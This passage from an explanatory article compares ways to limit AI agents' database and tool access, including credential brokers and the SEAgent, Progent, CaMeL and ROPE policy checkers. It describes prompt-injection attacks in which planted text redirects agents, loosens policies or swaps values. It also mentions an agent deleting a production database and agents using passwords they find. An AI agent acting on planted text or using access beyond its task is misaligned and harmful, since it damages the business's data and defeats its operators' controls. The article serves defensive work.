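The view makes almost no difference at first, because the agent can still log in as shop_owner. It becomes a real limit only once the production password is out of reach. The agent's direct production rights, $R_0$, then no longer lead to any others:

$$E_{\text{production}} = R_0 = \{\text{read the view late\_orders}\}$$

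An agent limited to a staging login may still be able to reach the production database if the staging server holds a hosting token that also covers production. The administrator therefore has to work out again what the agent can reach, this time starting from the staging login.

Tasks that change data need wider rights, but the database can still limit those rights. Dana's manager wanted to cancel 40 duplicate orders. The agent's role could have permission to update only the status column, and only for orders that a person has listed as duplicates. An agent that misread a date could then cancel at most those 40 orders instead of 400. But somebody would have to compile the list, which is probably most of the work the manager wanted to hand over.

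### Credential brokers and short-lived credentials

A credential broker is a program that holds secrets and makes calls for an agent. The agent's software sends the broker a request, such as a query for October's late orders, without a password. The broker checks which agent is asking, adds the password, sends the query to the database and returns the result. The password never enters the agent's chat history, so the agent can't leak it or pass it to a sub-agent. The broker must run under a different account from the agent, preferably on a different machine, or the agent may be able to read the broker's files.

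A broker protects the secret but doesn't necessarily limit its use. If the broker forwards any query under shop_owner, the agent still has all 160 table rights, although it can use them only through the broker. The broker therefore needs a narrow role or its own list of permitted operations. It is also a valuable target, because an intruder who takes it over gets every secret it holds.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a copied secret remains useful. When a task begins, a separate program could create a database login with only the rights the task needs and a password that expires after 15 minutes. The program would also have to close any sessions still open when the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend adjusting rights for each sub-task and revoking elevated rights as soon as it finishes.

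A short credential lifetime does little to stop misuse during the task itself. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. If a temporary login allows an agent to create accounts, the agent could also use it to create a permanent login. And if the agent can request any credential, short lifetimes only make it ask more often, so something has to check whether each request fits the task.

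### SEAgent's policies

Several research systems decide whether to allow each tool call by checking it against a policy before it runs. Unlike a database, they can base the decision on what the user asked for and what the agent has read. But they can check only the calls that pass through them, so a checker on the agent's defined tools would have missed the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway.

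Ji and colleagues built one such system, SEAgent, in January 2026. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program, and the programs can't change it. SEAgent has four parts:

- a graph that records how information has moved between users, agents, tools and document databases
- a store of policies
- an engine that compares the graph with the policies before each tool call
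- a memory that carries information from one request to the next

The policies rely on labels attached to tools, agents and document databases. Each tool's five labels describe whether it acts on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether the output is trustworthy, and whether the output is personal. Agents have a label for trustworthiness, and document databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

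A policy specifies a path through the graph, the labels that must appear on it, and whether the engine should allow the call, block it or ask the user. The engine checks more specific policies first and applies the first match. If no policy matches, it allows the call.

Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests. One blocks moderately or highly sensitive writes and executions after the agent has read untrusted external text. Another stops an agent from emailing out highly sensitive personal data. The other two block every tool except low-sensitivity ones when the path begins with an untrusted document database or an untrusted agent.

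Suppose the retailer labels its support tickets as untrusted external text and order cancellation as highly sensitive. Once the agent has read a ticket, SEAgent won't let it cancel an order, even if the ticket is a genuine request from the customer who placed that order.

Such a block would be too broad if it lasted forever, so SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each request. Clearing only the graph would be unsafe, because a planted instruction could stay in the context and take effect later, with no record of its source. When a new request depends on an earlier one, a separate model selects the relevant entries from memory, and SEAgent restores their links in the graph.

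SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% without a defence to 0%. It also reduced the rate to 0% on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, where attacks using text planted in a document database had succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases. In a separate demonstration, an untrusted search agent sent a smart-lock agent a request to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call.

Ji and colleagues measured how much SEAgent reduced an agent's performance on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could still complete under these policies. With SEAgent's memory switched on, the average share of correct tool calls was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for an undefended agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the share fell from 74.39% to 50%. In tests with several agents, results were better with SEAgent than without it, but the researchers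 had not applied the policies there, so those tests mainly measured the effect of its memory.

A version of the test without memory produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop these false alarms but would mean trusting pages that anyone can edit.

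Because the policies target hostile input, a stray token in a local file might not trigger any of the four.

### Progent, CaMeL and ROPE

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule allows, which is nearly the opposite of SEAgent's default. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them. The model writes the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

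Suppose Dana's manager asks an agent to do what Dana's latest email says. The first policy allows it only to read that email, which asks for a count of late orders in the logistics channel. The model now proposes new rules that allow a query and a message. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks this condition. Here the new rules allow more than the old ones, so they need approval. If the model later restricts messages to the logistics channel, that change takes effect automatically. Planted text might persuade the model to propose a rule that allows emailing out the customer list, but that change would also need approval.

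With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. The simulated user approved every expansion, so these results mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules.

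CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and web pages. CaMeL records the source of each value and can check that source before making a tool call. Planted text can't add a step to the program, but it may change a value. Ji and colleagues showed this with an example in which a homeowner asked an agent to let in a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Planted text in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, and CaMeL let the attacker in. SEAgent's policy on untrusted text might have blocked the attacker, but it would also have kept the daughter out.

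CaMeL also makes some tasks harder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model must write code to read a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers have to document the output format in advance, though only once for each set of tools. Checking the source of each value can be a bigger obstacle. When *SPA* (2026) tested such checks in another system that plans first, they cut successful attacks from four out of 949 to none, but also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. The checks typically rejected a value that came from an untrusted tool but was needed for the next step.

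*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to allow more of these values. For each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, a model chooses which sources may supply the value. It can allow the user's request, a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or the user's own protected records. The model sees only trusted information when it chooses. Ordinary software then checks every call that changes something or sends data out.

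If the homeowner had told the agent to take the ID from the daughter's message, ROPE could accept an ID from the daughter's authenticated account and reject one from a stranger. This works only if the platform can reliably identify senders and protect its records from tampering.

In tests of ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded across four models. The agents completed up to 84% as many tasks with ROPE as they did without a defence.

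### The three systems on the same tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Progent, CaMeL and ROPE using an attack that rewrites its planted text after each attempt. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
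|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | Not given | Not given |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it also prevented more than half of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. Progent prevented few such tasks on AgentDojo but most of them on AgentDyn, probably because an open-ended request gives little indication of which tools the agent will need. ROPE has the best balance between stopping attacks and completing tasks on AgentDyn. ROPE's own paper reports a lower completion rate, 36.7%, for the same model and benchmark, so the exact figures seem to depend on the set-up.

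The differences in security nearly disappear with a newer model. On AgentDojo, only 8.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini without a defence, and six or seven of 389 succeeded with each of the three systems. Progent completed the most tasks, 73.7%, compared with 66.7% for ROPE and 52.6% for CaMeL. A company with a newer model and fairly predictable tasks might therefore do better with Progent than with ROPE.

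These benchmarks test agents against planted instructions, not whether an agent uses a password it finds on its own. ROPE allows every read-only call, and Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task in their AgentDojo tests. Neither approach would necessarily stop the retailer's agent from reading the project folder, so the company would still need to keep the production password out of that folder.

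### Who writes the policy?

Policies written by hand can have gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls and stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. The policy allowed one attack in which the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious calls directly, to simulate a model fully controlled by an attacker. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checks, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of tools.

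A rule can also allow harmful actions while blocking legitimate ones. In the NOMOS tests, planted text redirected payments to payees the user already had, so a list of known payees would not have stopped them. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), such a list reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That test had only 20 cases per condition, and both models resisted the attack on their own.

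Having a model write the policy saves work, and even a crude version can help. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed a defence in which a model picks the tools for a task before the agent starts. With this defence, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40.2% for one that marked outside text as data. The agent completed 69.7% of tasks, about the same as without a defence. However, Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of filter reduced the number of completed tasks in their tests, so it is still uncertain how much such filters interfere with an agent's work.

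The model can only work from the user's request. "Change my address to 12 Mill Lane" specifies the action and the value, but for "do everything on my to-do list" the agent must get both from a document. With no defence in place, the fixed attack in AutoDojo succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases when the request was fully specified and 87.5% when it left the action open. Open requests are also difficult for a policy writer, which must either block most of the work or let the document determine what to allow.

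*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent's model to loosen its own policy. Progent now requires approval for any expansion of the policy, which addresses this warning but relies on the person who approves it. The solver also can't detect whether the initial policy was too broad.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest, so an employee who has no right to delete the firewall logs might be able to have an agent delete them. Companies therefore need to check the user's own rights and set fixed rules that a request can't override. Progent supports such rules.

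### Agents that work through a screen

When an agent clicks and types through a website, a policy checker gets much less information about each action than it would from a tool call. A tool call might name an order and the action "cancel", but a click supplies only a position on the screen, which could be "Save" on one page and "Cancel all orders" on the next. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle such agents, and suggest confining clicks to a permitted part of the screen. That seems fragile, because a website can move its buttons.

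Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more promising approach, ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Cancelling an order usually requires a message to the server, whatever the agent clicks, and a policy can block that message. ceLLMate needs the website's developers to explain what its messages mean.

The retailer could also give the agent a website account that can view orders but not cancel them. The server would then refuse any attempt to cancel an order, whichever button the agent clicked.

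### Approvals that people read

All of these systems may have to ask a person when the rules don't settle a case. Users already accept most of the permission prompts they see, so more prompts may not add much scrutiny. In SEAgent, a user can also choose to always allow a pattern, so one hasty approval can create a permanent exception.

Progent needs relatively few approvals, because only 6% of its policy updates in the AgentDojo tests expanded the policy. But if the retailer's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day with three updates each, reviewers would still receive 1,800 requests daily. Nobody could examine them all as carefully as the reviewer in the Progent tests, who reduced successful attacks to zero.

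It makes more sense to save approvals for actions that could do serious harm if they went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact, probability and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

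The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. A confirmation field in the request doesn't help, because the agent can fill it in. The approval prompt should also describe the action's effect. A manager may approve "delete volume 7f3a" without thinking, but is more likely to stop at "delete the production database, last backed up three months ago". The system that carries out the deletion should write this description, because the agent may wrongly believe that the volume belongs to staging.

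### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Approvals sometimes fail, so a company also needs a way to undo the damage. With delayed deletion, a system hides the data or takes it out of use immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. The agent's credential must not allow the agent to shorten the wait or permanently erase the data early. The retailer could let the agent mark individual orders as deleted and have a separate account erase them a week later.

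The delay before a deletion becomes permanent must be longer than the company might take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, and Railway's 48-hour period is already over. A longer delay costs more in storage and may conflict with a legal duty to erase customers' data promptly. Delaying deletion also can't undo a disclosure, and it doesn't help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it.

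Backups can help recover overwritten data, provided the agent can't destroy them too. At least one copy should be in a separate account, where no credential the agent can reach is able to delete or overwrite it. A copy in another data centre doesn't meet this requirement if the same hosting token controls both places. The program that makes the backups should be able to add new ones but not remove old ones, since the agent might find the program's credential too.

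The company's loss also depends on the age of the latest backup. Suppose the retailer takes 2,400 orders a day, spread evenly, and makes a backup at 2 a.m. If the data were deleted at 5 p.m., the retailer would lose 15 hours of orders, or about 1,500. PostgreSQL can also keep a continuous record of changes, which lets an administrator restore the database to a moment just before the deletion. That record needs the same protection as the backups.

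Unnoticed changes are harder to recover from. If an agent alters prices and nobody notices for six weeks, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have only copies with the wrong prices. Also keeping one backup a month for a year would cost little more and preserve a copy from before the change.
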